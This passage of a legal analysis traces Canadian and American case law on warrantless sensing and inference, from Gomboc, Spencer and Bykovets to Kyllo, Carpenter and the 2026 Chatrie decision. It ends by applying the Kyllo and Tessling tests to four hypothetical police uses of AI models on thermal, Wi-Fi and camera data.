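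The dissenters gave the regulation little weight. They wrote that an ordinary customer signing up for electricity would not know about it and would probably not read it as permission for this kind of monitoring. Enmax also had no such data on file and collected the readings because the police asked. The police unit normally applied for a warrant when it wanted a recorder on a transformer on private land. Blue Line's *Supreme Court restores guilty verdict in Calgary grow op case* quotes the dissenters calling the decision an "incremental but ominous step".

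Five of the nine judges, Abella and the two who joined her plus the two dissenters, therefore treated what the police inferred from electricity use as private information. The government won because three of those five thought the regulation had removed the expectation of privacy. Gomboc is weak authority for the police where no such regulation exists or where a customer has asked for confidentiality.

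It also shows how judges are limited to the evidence the parties present. Deschamps's finding depended on what witnesses had told one trial judge about one device, although Hart had already inferred showers and bed-making from household electricity in 1989, using a finer instrument than the one on Gomboc's line.

### Spencer: the subject of a search includes what it reveals

In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), four years after Gomboc, the Court changed how judges describe what police have obtained. Police in Saskatoon had linked an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to child pornography. They asked the internet provider Shaw for the customer's name and address, and Shaw handed them over without a warrant, as University of Toronto's *2014 SCC 43* recounts. The Court held that the request was a search.

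Justice Thomas Cromwell, who had sided with Deschamps in Gomboc, wrote for a unanimous Court that judges must consider the tendency of information "to support inferences in relation to other personal information", as well as the information itself. A name and street address alone are about as private as a telephone book entry, but the police already knew what someone had done through the internet connection and could use the customer's name to infer who was probably responsible. Cromwell therefore defined the subject of the search as the identity of a customer whose connection was linked to particular online activity that police had monitored.

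Cromwell took the word "tends" from *Plant*, where Sopinka had said that the biographical core includes information that "tends to reveal" intimate details of a person's life. The phrase had not helped Plant himself, but Cromwell emphasised it. Binnie had also considered inferences in *Tessling*, but he asked mainly what the heat image could support by itself, whereas Spencer's name and address became revealing only when combined with something else the police knew.

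The Court extended this approach to text messages in *R. v. Marakah* (2017), where McLachlin counted inferences about people's associations and activities as part of the conversation that police had obtained. In *R. v. Reeves* (2018), police took a home computer that a man shared with his spouse. The Court held that they needed a warrant to take the computer as well as to search its files, because taking it gave them the means to reach private data. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned differently about the unmonitored beeper in *Karo*.

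In *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), a high school teacher in London, Ontario, had used a camera hidden in a pen to film female students, often focusing on their breasts, in classrooms and corridors where anyone in the school could see them. The state charged him with voyeurism, an offence that applies only if the person filmed could reasonably expect privacy. Chief Justice Richard Wagner drew on the section 8 cases and held that the students could reasonably expect it. He wrote that privacy is not all or nothing, and that accepting a passing glance does not mean accepting a close, permanent recording. One of his examples was a drone that takes high-resolution photographs of sunbathers at a public pool.

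Jarvis makes it harder to count against an accused, as Binnie did in Tessling, that a camera recorded only what was exposed to the public. A court should now also ask how someone recorded what was exposed, and for what purpose. But Jarvis did not decide whether police conduct is a search, and three of the nine judges objected to importing section 8 reasoning into a criminal offence.

### Bykovets: a number that reveals nothing on its own

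*Spencer* protected the name behind an IP address but did not settle whether police need approval to get the address itself. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), Calgary police were investigating someone who had used other people's credit card data to buy gift cards online from a liquor store. Moneris, the company that processed the payments, voluntarily gave them two IP addresses. A public website showed that the addresses belonged to the internet provider TELUS. Police then obtained an order for the customers' names, as *Spencer* required, and learned that the customers were Andrei Bykovets and his father. After police searched both homes, a trial judge convicted Bykovets of 14 offences.

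That judge held that the request to Moneris was not a search, because an IP address alone does not lead to an internet user or disclose anything about one. Two of the three judges on the Alberta Court of Appeal agreed, writing of the IP address, "Standing alone, it reveals nothing." At that stage the police knew only that an unknown person at an unknown address was committing fraud. Their reasoning is close to Binnie's about the "meaningless" heat image.

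The defence had filed an expert report, however, and the Crown accepted its contents. The report described two ways to identify a person from an IP address. One is to ask the internet provider, which has required a court order since Spencer. The other is to use the records of a company like Google or Facebook, which logs the IP address of everyone who visits its site and may be able to identify visitors from what they do there.

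After hearing the appeal twice, the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four and ordered a new trial. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote for the majority that IP addresses "are not just meaningless numbers". She reasoned that section 8 exists to prevent intrusions before they happen, so a court must consider everything a piece of information tends to reveal, including facts the police never looked for. It therefore did not matter that these officers had wanted the addresses only to apply for a Spencer order.

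She then explained how an IP address can reveal private matters without a Spencer order. The activity linked to it may be intimate even while the user is anonymous, for example on a dating site or in a medical chatroom. Police may also compare the address with their own databases or with a company's records. In a Vermont case she cited, records that the social network MySpace gave to police showed that one address had been used to log in to a suspect's account more than 100 times in a week. Police may also find a name through the address, if someone using it opens an email account that contains one.

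Karakatsanis went furthest beyond Tessling in her argument about combined data sets. She wrote that courts must increasingly consider how data sets affect privacy in combination. She quoted a textbook by Nader Hasan and colleagues, who write that information may "at first blush appear mundane" and yet be "profoundly revealing" beside other data. Binnie had also called Tessling's heat data "mundane", but his analysis went little further. MacKinnon had accused the Court in 2007 of ignoring this aggregation problem.

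She weighed these risks against the burden on the police, which she considered small. A judge can order a company to disclose such data if police have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and a justice of the peace is available at any hour. She denied that her reasoning made every step of an investigation a search.

Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting with Wagner and two other judges, accepted that the subject of a search includes the inferences it supports, but she wanted evidence for those inferences rather than "mere conjectures or hypotheses". In Kang-Brown, the record had shown how reliably the dog could identify a bag's contents. In Gomboc, on her reading, it had shown only electricity use. In this case, it showed that an IP address alone revealed the name of an internet provider, which she thought was hardly more private than the electricity use in Plant or the heat in Tessling.

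She had a good answer to the worry about Google, which was that police in this case had not asked Google for anything, and the Crown conceded that Spencer would have required them to get judicial approval first. She did not decide what should happen when a company volunteers its records. The majority was unwilling to leave that question open, because by the time a company volunteered records, police would already have the IP address and the company would be deciding how much to tell them.

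Côté also accused the majority of relying on facts not proved at trial. She wrote that a court must consider facts "as they are, not as they might be", citing the passages in which Binnie had confined Tessling to existing technology. She warned that the new requirement would slow investigations of crimes against children. Her criticism about unproved facts has force where Karakatsanis described how social media companies infer their users' age and interests and treated this as common knowledge. It has less force against the central point that records can be combined, because the expert had described this and the Crown had not disputed it.

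The main limit of Bykovets for sensor data is that the case concerned an IP address, which is an exact label. If the same address appears in two databases for the same period, police can join the records and know they concern the same connection. A warm wall or a disturbed Wi-Fi signal has no such label and only makes some conclusion more probable. Karakatsanis did not say how strong a tendency to reveal has to be, and did not need to for an IP address.

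### What remains of Tessling

The Supreme Court of Canada has not overruled Tessling. In Bykovets, Karakatsanis's majority opinion used Tessling's four-part framework and its account of the balance between privacy and public safety. Côté's dissent relied on Tessling's conclusion about heat and its requirement that courts decide on present facts. The Court cited Tessling again in June 2024, in a dispute between an Ontario school board and a teachers' union. Under Tessling, police therefore still do not conduct a search when they photograph a house with a heat camera like the one used in 1999.

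The courts' reasoning has changed more than the result. The words "tends to reveal" in *Bykovets* come from *Plant*, a case about household electricity, and they are not specific to the internet. A court that takes them seriously should ask what a heat image reveals together with the power records and other data available to the police, even if the image would be useless alone. A prosecutor could still argue that *Bykovets* is about the internet, since Karakatsanis repeatedly stressed how much computers and websites store.

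Courts can still follow Binnie's emphasis on present capability after this change. Karakatsanis considered what police and companies could already do with an IP address, whether or not the Calgary officers had done it. On this reading, a court deciding what a heat image tends to reveal would consider what existing programs can infer from it, even if the police did not run them, but not what imagined programs might infer. Someone still has to prove what the existing programs can do, and Côté's dissent shows that four of nine judges wanted that proof in the trial record.

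*Bykovets* applies less to the later analysis of data, because the search in that case was the request to Moneris. But Canadian law sometimes requires a second approval. In *R. v. Vu* (2013), the Court held that police who have a warrant for a home need specific authorization to search the computers inside it, because a computer stores an almost limitless amount of information, some of it without the user's knowledge. That reasoning might extend to months of stored readings from a home, but it fits a single heat image much less well.

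In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Singer*, which concerned police on a driveway and did not involve a sensor. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2026), two RCMP officers looking for a drunk driver saw a matching truck outside a house, with a man apparently asleep at the wheel. They knocked on the window, got no answer, opened the door and smelled alcohol. Justice Mahmud Jamal, writing for five of the nine judges, held that police may walk up a driveway to speak to someone, as other visitors may, but that these officers breached section 8 when they opened the door. He still allowed the evidence because the officers seemed to have reasonably misunderstood the law.

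The permission in *Singer* is for conversation, so an officer who walks up a driveway to take sensor readings is probably closer to the officers in *Evans*, who knocked on a door to sniff for marijuana. An officer who takes the same readings from the street does not need the householder's permission to be there, and a court would have to decide that case on what the readings tend to reveal.

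## American courts after Kyllo, 2005 to 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court and the Supreme Court of Canada drew opposite conclusions from the accuracy of sniffer dogs. Canadian judges called a sniff a search because it points so directly to what is in a bag. The American Court held that sniffing a car is not a search because a well-trained dog reveals only a crime.

### Dogs on the highway and at the front door

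In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court voted six to two to uphold a drug dog's sniff of a car during a traffic stop. An Illinois state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles an hour on an interstate. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague who had overheard the radio call walked the dog around the car. The dog reacted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. The stop lasted less than ten minutes. A judge later sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison.

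Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a technique that reveals only contraband intrudes on no privacy that the law protects. He had dissented in Kyllo and now had to explain why it came out differently. He wrote that it had been "critical" that the thermal imager could detect lawful activity, and he quoted Scalia's line about the lady of the house and her sauna. In his 2001 dissent, Stevens had dismissed the sauna example because that imager could not identify a sauna. Scalia joined the new opinion, which did not mention the public-use proviso.

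Stevens's account of Kyllo is narrower than Scalia's original rule, which covered any information about the interior of a home, whether or not it concerned lawful activity. Under Stevens's account, police could argue that they need no warrant for a program that can output only "marijuana lamps" or nothing. But the comparison with a dog fails if the program works from a recording. A dog keeps no record of the other smells in a car, whereas readings detailed enough to identify lamps will usually show lawful activities too. A court would have to decide whether to apply the test to the recording or to the output.

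Justice David Souter, dissenting, rejected the premise that dogs are reliable. "The infallible dog," he wrote, "is a creature of legal fiction." He cited a dog with a 71 percent accuracy rate, another that courts had accepted although it gave false positives between 7 and 38 percent of the time, and artificial tests with false positives of 12.5 to 60 percent. When a dog is wrong, officers open the bag or trunk and see whatever lawful things are in it. Stevens replied that Caballes had put no evidence of error rates in the record, and that a mistaken alert reveals nothing private by itself. The second point is true, but the police use the alert to justify opening the trunk. Souter thought it made no difference that a thermal imager discloses details immediately, while a dog's alert leads to disclosure only after officers search.

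Eight years later, in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a dog sniff at a house. After an unverified tip, Miami-Dade detectives brought a drug dog to Joelis Jardines's front porch. The dog signaled that it smelled drugs at the base of the door, and the detectives used the alert to get a warrant and found marijuana plants. Scalia, writing for five justices, held that they had conducted a search because they had physically intruded on the porch, which counts as part of the home. He reasoned that custom lets a visitor walk up, knock and wait briefly, but not bring a police dog to look for evidence.

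Florida argued that police had used dogs for centuries. Scalia took this as an appeal to the public-use proviso and rejected it, because a tool's age is irrelevant once officers have physically intruded. An officer on a porch therefore cannot rely on the proviso, however common his sensor is.

Justice Elena Kagan joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately, with Ginsburg and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, that Kyllo had already decided the case. In her view, a trained drug dog was a device not in general public use, and the detectives had used it to learn what was inside a home. She said such dogs are to "the poodle down the street" as high-powered binoculars are to plain glass. Her comparison helps with a question the Kyllo majority left open, how broadly to define the device. Kagan thought the relevant device was a dog trained to detect narcotics, which is not in general public use, even though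 dogs in general are.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting for four justices, answered that Kyllo was about new technology, while people have kept dogs for some 12,000 years. He also thought that people know smells escape from a house, and that a reasonable person would not count on those smells staying too faint for a human to detect. Brookings' *Supreme Court Finds the Use of a Drug Sniffing Dog* points out that the majority did not address a dog, or an inanimate sensor, on the public sidewalk in front of the house. Three justices would have applied Kyllo there, four would have found no search, and Scalia and Thomas, the other two in the majority, did not say.

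### Radar and electricity meters

Police in Wichita, Kansas, had an arrest warrant for Steven Denson, a convicted armed robber who had stopped reporting to his probation officer. Such a warrant lets officers enter a suspect's home if they have reason to believe he is there. Before entering, they used a hand-held Doppler radar that could detect breathing and movement from outside, and it detected someone inside. They found Denson and several guns he could not lawfully possess.

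Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote in the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Denson* (2014) that using such a powerful tool without a warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions", and he cited Kyllo. He did not decide those questions, because the officers had enough other evidence that Denson was inside the house. Denson had recently opened its utility account. He had reported no earnings, so he might well be at home at 8:30 on a weekday morning. He was also hiding from the police, and the electricity meter was, in one officer's words, "going crazy". Gorsuch admitted that none of these facts meant much alone, but together they gave a fair probability that Denson was inside.

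A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Judge Gorsuch on arrest warrants and Doppler radar devices* (2014), concluded that the radar scan had to be a search under Kyllo. This is hard to dispute, because the radar revealed something about the inside of a home that the officers could otherwise have learned only by going in, and Scalia had named a "Radar Flashlight" among the devices his rule was meant to cover. Gorsuch did not discuss the public-use proviso, but a police radar of this kind is unlikely to count as technology in general public use.

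Denson also argued that the officers' second step, a quick sweep of the house for other people who might attack them, was unlawful. Gorsuch reasoned that if the radar had shown only one person inside, the officers could not have claimed to fear a second, since the government "cannot take the benefit" of a questionable scan without accepting its disadvantages. But the record contained no evidence about how far into the house the radar could detect people, or whether it could tell one person from several, so he let the sweep stand. Gaps in the trial record had limited the Canadian judges in *Gomboc* in the same way.

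The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the utility that sells its residents electricity. With an $11 million federal grant, the city replaced their meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data. A group of residents sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), Judge Michael Kanne wrote for a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one.

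Kanne accepted that it takes inference from the readings to conclude that a resident is showering or asleep, but he cited Scalia's rejection in Kyllo of the "extraordinary assertion" that nothing learned through inference can be the product of a search. He thought police could track a home's electricity use over time, compare it with the known pattern of grow lamps, and reach the conclusion Elliott had reached about Kyllo's house with far more confidence than Elliott had. They could also do this with little effort "for many homes over many years."

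*Naperville* is stronger authority on the law than on what smart meters can do, because the court never tested how much the readings revealed. The residents were appealing a refusal to let them amend their complaint, so the judges had to accept their plausible allegations, including that 15-minute data showed when people ate and which appliances they used. Some of this is doubtful, because short uses of an appliance, such as boiling a kettle, can fall between two readings. Sleeping hours, absences and electric car charging are much easier to see at that interval.

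The Seventh Circuit discussed the public-use proviso more fully than any court had before in these cases. Kanne read it to require that a technology be both widely available and routinely used by the general public. Smart meters did not qualify, because only "a portion of a highly specialized industry" had adopted them. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that the protection therefore lasts only until smart meters come into general public use. How soon that happens depends on whose use counts. If a court counts the homes that have a smart meter, the city can help to end the residents' protection by installing more of them. If it counts people who read their neighbours' meters, the protection may never end. Kanne's words "used by the general public" favour the second reading, but his remark about the industry suggests he was thinking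 of adoption of the meters.

The city also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that residents had voluntarily shared their data by buying electricity. Kanne replied that there was no third party, since the city ran the utility, and that nobody accepts near-constant monitoring just by having electricity at home. He distinguished an Eighth Circuit case in which police had later obtained traditional meter readings from a utility.

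The court found the search reasonable without a warrant partly because utility employees, not police, collected the data, and they were not looking for crimes. A city policy also helped to make the collection lawful by barring the utility from giving the data to police without a warrant or court order. The court also considered the benefits of smart meters, which let the utility restore power faster, charge less when demand was low and send fewer people to read meters. Kanne warned that the conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to get.

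### A month of public journeys

*Kyllo*'s rule does not apply directly outside the home, and under *Knotts* police could follow a car on public roads without conducting a search. Aggregation made that position hard to keep, because a month of drives may reveal where someone sleeps, worships, works and gets medical treatment, while one drive past a clinic reveals little. American lawyers often call this reasoning the mosaic theory.

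In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS device to a car that Antoine Jones used and tracked the car for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Scalia's opinion for a five-justice majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though Jones had driven on public roads.

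Those two opinions gave different reasons. Alito, writing for four, argued that following a car for weeks used to be so costly that people could expect the police not to do it. Sotomayor thought that even brief tracking could reveal a great deal, because some trips are private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. The difference became important once police asked for only a few hours of data, because Alito's reason depends on how long the police watch.

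By then, police could track a person without attaching a device to a car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a series of store robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The records listed 12,898 locations over 127 days, about 101 a day. One carrier had been ordered to produce only seven days of records. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices of the Supreme Court, held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

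The government objected that the records were imprecise. They placed the phone only within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, so investigators had to infer that Carpenter had been at a particular shop. Roberts replied that Kyllo had rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". Investigators could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements, and the prosecutor had thought the records accurate enough to stress to the jury.

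That passage goes beyond *Kyllo*'s footnotes. The inference in *Kyllo* was short, from a warm wall to a warm room, and it concerned a home. The records in *Carpenter* showed a series of large areas, mostly outdoors, and the privacy interest lay in what someone could piece together from them. The Court therefore considered what an analyst could deduce from the records, combined with other evidence, when deciding whether police needed a warrant to obtain them. *Spencer* and *Bykovets* take a similar approach in Canada. Roberts still treated obtaining the records, not the deduction, as the search.

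He also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because simply using a phone sends its location to the carrier. But he called the decision narrow. The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) notes that the Court did not question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras" and expressed no view on lists of every phone that connected to a given tower. The American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt* finds that the Court left the third-party doctrine unrevised and raised new doubts about *Katz*. Lower courts had to work out how much of Carpenter applied to cameras.

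### One pixel per person, and cameras on a pole

In 2020 Baltimore's police department hired a company to fly planes over the city with wide-angle cameras. The cameras took about one picture a second in daylight and covered most of the city, but each person appeared as roughly one pixel, so no one could see a face, a skin colour or a number plate. After a shooting or robbery, analysts could trace the movements of people and vehicles to and from the scene. The company kept the pictures for 45 days.

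Community activists sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the full Fourth Circuit ruled for them by eight votes to seven. The city had already ended the flights. Chief Judge Roger Gregory accepted that a dot alone does not identify anyone. But a dot that leaves a house in the morning and returns in the evening is probably someone who lives there, and police could compare its path with street cameras and number-plate readers. Relying on Carpenter, he held that police conducted a search when they accessed the data, even though they needed such deductions to identify people.

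Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, stressed that the planes recorded only anonymous dots and that police needed other, lawful tools to identify the person behind one. The planes also couldn't take usable pictures at night, so a track usually ended at dusk. These limits make the pictures less complete than Carpenter's phone records, but they don't defeat Gregory's argument, because most people spend the night at home and police can easily pick up a track there the next day. Of the cases described here, this one is closest to Tessling's situation, because a crude image from a plane revealed little alone and the majority protected it for what police could work out by combining it with other records.

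Three weeks later, a Seventh Circuit panel decided *United States v. Tuggle* (2021) for the government. Officers investigating a methamphetamine ring had mounted three cameras on public utility poles near Travis Tuggle's home in Mattoon, Illinois. The cameras recorded the outside of the house day and night for about 18 months, and officers could zoom and turn them remotely. The footage showed more than 100 visits that the government took to be drug deliveries. Tuggle argued that using the cameras was a search of his home, and that 18 months of recording was a search even if a single day was not.

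Judge Joel Flaum rejected the first argument partly because of the public-use proviso. He reasoned that cameras are everywhere, in phones, laptops and doorbells, and that the pole cameras had recorded only what a passer-by could see. As Stevens had predicted in 2001, the proviso helped the police because a technology had spread. But the result depends on how a court describes the device. Cameras are in general public use, but few people keep a remote-controlled camera trained on someone else's house for a year and a half. If Flaum had followed Kagan's approach to the drug dog in *Jardines*, he would have compared the pole cameras with ordinary doorbell cameras and might have found them quite different.

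Flaum then considered aggregation. The cameras stayed in one place, so they did not show where Tuggle went when he left, and they recorded only events after police had installed them. He thought the footage therefore gave a less complete account of a person's movements than the records in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. He was uneasy about the outcome and worried about a future of constant filming, but thought the U.S. Supreme Court or Congress should set the limit.

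His distinction is sound for movements but weaker for life at home, since 18 months of filming one front door can show who lives there, when they sleep and who visits. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Tafoya* (2021) that three months of filming a fenced yard from a pole was a search. In 2022 the six judges of the First Circuit split evenly over whether an eight-month recording was a search.

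### Chatrie: two hours taken from a larger record

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report which phones were inside a virtual boundary at a given time. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

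The boundary was a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google's Location History service logged a user's phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google listed, without names, the phones inside the circle in the half hour before and the half hour after the robbery. There were 19.
2. Officers picked nine of these, and Google showed where they had been over two hours, inside the circle or not.
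3. Officers picked three, and Google named their owners. One was Okello Chatrie.

The Fourth Circuit, which had decided the Baltimore case in 2021, split seven to seven in 2025 over whether this was a search. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was. Kagan wrote for five justices, including Roberts, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. Alito, Thomas and Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

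Kagan found Google's records more revealing than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 locations a day instead of 101. The government mainly argued that two hours was too short to count. It said that one stop at a doctor's office does not show why the patient went. Kagan answered this argument about inference with Sotomayor's list from *Jones*. She reasoned that a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private even if the police have to guess the reason. She added that officers can choose a place and time specifically to see who attended an event such as a political rally.

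Kagan also gave a broader reason, taken from *Kyllo*, that once the Amendment covers something, its protection does not vary with "the quality or quantity of information" that police obtain. Her examples included the thermal scan, which was unlikely to show anything intimate, and the FBI's brief recordings in *Katz*. Scalia had used that phrase to describe the protection of the home. Kagan applied it to the kind of record a phone company keeps, about a man who, as far as the evidence showed, had not gone home during the two hours. This moves American law further from *Tessling*, where the nature and quality of the information largely decided the case.

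Under this principle, however, a court does not measure how much police learned once the Fourth Amendment applies, but it must still decide which kinds of data the Amendment covers. Kagan decided that for phone locations by considering how revealing the whole database was. Officers could pick any two hours from a record of nearly everything a person had done, so taking only a short extract did little to limit their power. Aggregation therefore still matters after Chatrie, but the relevant collection is everything police can draw on, not only the part they take.

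At oral argument the government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan called this approach "foreign to the way the Fourth Amendment works". In her view, whether surveillance is a search cannot depend on its results, because an officer does not know them in advance. This generalizes Scalia's argument about the sauna and contradicts Rehnquist's position at the Kyllo hearing, where he wanted to judge only what the imager had actually done.

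The U.S. Supreme Court also declined to apply the third-party doctrine. The government had stressed that only about a third of Google's account holders had switched Location History on, and said that the case would be much closer if 80 percent had. Kagan asked what percentage would be enough, and whether users would lose their protection if a popular feature became less popular. None of the opinions mentions Kyllo's public-use proviso, but her questions pose an equal problem for it, because it also makes a constitutional right depend on how many people use a product. Under the proviso, however, wider use reduces protection instead of increasing it.

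Gorsuch would have abandoned the *Katz* test. He considered the location records Chatrie's own property, and so "effects" under the Fourth Amendment, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them. He took his definition of a search from a footnote in *Kyllo*, which quotes an 1828 dictionary that defines searching as looking over or through something in order to find something. By that definition, the government searched twice, first when it made Google go through the data and again when officers "later examined that data" themselves and demanded more.

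Alito thought that police had obtained none of Chatrie's property. Google had used its files to produce a spreadsheet of facts about where certain phones had been, and in his view nobody owns facts about his own movements. He compared Chatrie to a man who writes a private memoir of his crimes and cannot object if police question the proofreader. When a company analyses its records on police orders and hands over only the answer, Gorsuch considers the company's work itself a government search, while Alito thinks the customer has no property right in the answer.

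Alito also warned that the majority's rule would extend to other records, because bank records, shopping histories and search histories can be as revealing as locations, and large companies have reasons to combine them. He cited Kyllo among cases in which the Court had weighed a technology's capabilities, prevalence, cost and precision, which suggests he sees general use as one factor among many. Barrett, in a one-paragraph dissent, accepted Carpenter but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements that were public anyway.

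The decision may have little effect on geofence warrants themselves. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Chatrie may still lose, because the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid or whether the evidence could be used even if the warrant was invalid.

### Data the police already hold

After Chatrie, police conduct a search when they obtain a company's record of a phone's location, even if the record covers a short period and shows little. The decision gives much less guidance about later running a new program on a recording that police obtained without a search, such as pole camera footage under Tuggle.

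Kagan's statement that a search is lawful or unlawful from the start can help either side. A defendant can argue that police cannot excuse an intrusive measurement by showing that their software found nothing in it. But a prosecutor can argue that if recording the footage was not a search at the time, a discovery made years later cannot turn it into one. To win, the defendant would have to show that running the program was a separate search with its own start.

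Older cases give that argument some support. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), federal agents already had a white powder that had fallen from a damaged parcel. The Supreme Court still asked whether testing the powder was a further search, and held that it was not, because the test could show only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated the chemical analysis of a worker's blood or urine as an invasion of privacy separate from taking the sample. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it held that police who have lawfully taken a phone from someone they arrest generally need a warrant to search it.

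In all of these cases, lawful possession of a thing did not settle whether officials could examine it. But the things were a parcel's contents, a bodily sample and a phone, each of which belonged to or came from a particular person. It is harder to say that a householder has rights in a police video of his front door. Gorsuch's view that officers search when they examine data would protect people most directly, but it depends on the data being the suspect's property. A company's customer may be able to show that from the contract, but the occupant of a warm house has no contract with the officer who photographed it.

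Combining records is even harder for courts to regulate. In Carpenter, the Court took into account what police could deduce from phone records "in combination with other information", but police had to get those records from carriers, and a judge could require a warrant for that. If police already lawfully hold ten sets of data that each reveal little, they may acquire nothing new when they combine them. Kagan objected to a grace period for location data because nobody could say whether it should last two hours or six days, or when the clock should reset. A rule that made adding the tenth set of data a search, but not the ninth, would have the same problem. Kagan avoided that problem by protecting all phone location data, but a court could not protect every harmless record.

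Judges can also limit analysis by requiring that a search be reasonable. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court let police take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, partly because a statute restricted what officials could do with the samples. In *Naperville*, the city's promise not to share meter data freely with police also helped show that the search was reasonable. Judges can apply this requirement only after finding that a search occurred.

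A warrant can contain limits too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan in *Chatrie* but would also have held the second and third steps of the warrant invalid. The warrant stated only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", without saying how. Officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones, then reduced the request to nine because Google insisted. For three of the nine, the data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. The U.S. Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether a magistrate must approve the criteria officers use to move from one step to the next.

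## Both tests applied to four AI systems

American judges have seen few cases about AI surveillance. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that this case law was still in its "nascency", and it drew most of its examples from cameras that read licence plates, not sensors aimed at homes. Four invented police uses can show what the Kyllo and Tessling tests would do with AI inference:

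1. Police fly a drone with a thermal camera past a house several times a night for a week. A model compares how the walls, windows and vents warm and cool, and estimates who is in which room.
2. An officer parks a van in the street with an ordinary Wi-Fi card inside. It logs the unencrypted measurements that the home's laptops send to the router. A model names the occupants by comparing their movements with recordings that police made of them earlier.
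3. Police install cameras and thermal sensors in a public square. A model looks for signs of illness in how passers-by walk and how warm their skin is.
4. In 2023 a city's housing office lawfully photographed every house from the air with a thermal camera, to decide who should get insulation grants. In 2026 police run a better model on the stored pictures. It estimates which houses had marijuana lamps and how many bedrooms people were using.

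The police have no warrant and face no emergency. Their models are often right and sometimes wrong. The table gives the more likely answer to each question.

| Question | Drone | Wi-Fi receiver | Public square | Old heat survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyllo: sense-enhancing technology? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The camera, yes; the model, doubtful |
| Kyllo: information about a home's interior? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
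| Kyllo: entry otherwise needed? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kyllo: not in general public use? | Probably | The card is common, the model is not | Does not arise | Probably |
| Search under Kyllo? | Yes | Probably | No; *Katz* applies instead | Not the analysis alone; perhaps the handover to police |
| Tessling: place | Home | Home | Public square | Home |
| Tessling: in public view? | Outer surfaces only | Signals reach the street, but nobody can read them unaided | Gait, yes; skin temperature, no | Outer surfaces only |
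| Tessling: abandoned? | No | No | No | No |
| Tessling: already held by others? | No | No | No | Yes, by the housing office |
| Tessling: intimate details? | Yes, if the model works | Yes, if the model works | Yes, if the model works | Not in 2023; probably in 2026 |
| Search under Tessling? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Depends on the date the court chooses |
| Main problem | Protection may lapse as drones spread | Is "the technology" the sensor or the model? | Kyllo stops at the home | New analysis of old data |

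### The drone

*Kyllo* works best for the system that estimates who is in each room. Scalia counted the relative warmth of rooms as information about the interior, so this estimate must count too. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted its concern in *Karo* that a beeper could show whether an article, "or a person, for that matter", was in a home at a particular time. Without the system, officers could watch the front door to see who goes in, but they would have to enter to learn which rooms people use.

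The dissenters in *Kyllo* would probably have agreed. Stevens wrote that the scan would have been like the bug in *Katz* if the imager had "presented a view of the heat-generating activity inside". A map of people in rooms comes close to such a view. Stevens also dismissed as "pure hyperbole" the majority's fear of technology that could discern all human activity in a home. The drone's model cannot discern all human activity either, but it does far more than the Agema 210 did.

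The government's best reply is the public-use proviso. Anyone can buy a drone, and thermal cameras for phones have been on sale since 2014. In *Tuggle*, the pole-camera case, the Seventh Circuit relied partly on the police having used "a technology in public use". But hardly anyone flies a thermal camera past a neighbour's bedroom, and Scalia in his footnote and the court in *Naperville* both looked for routine use. The government's argument is therefore weak now, but it will become stronger if people start using thermal drones to inspect roofs or find lost pets.

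An officer applying *Kyllo* can tell before take-off that the flight needs a warrant. Nobody has to prove how accurate the model is, and the flight needs a warrant even if the model reports that an occupied house is empty. Police could still fly a drone without a warrant during a hostage-taking, because they may search without one in an emergency. Kagan noted in *Chatrie* that her decision did not affect that exception.

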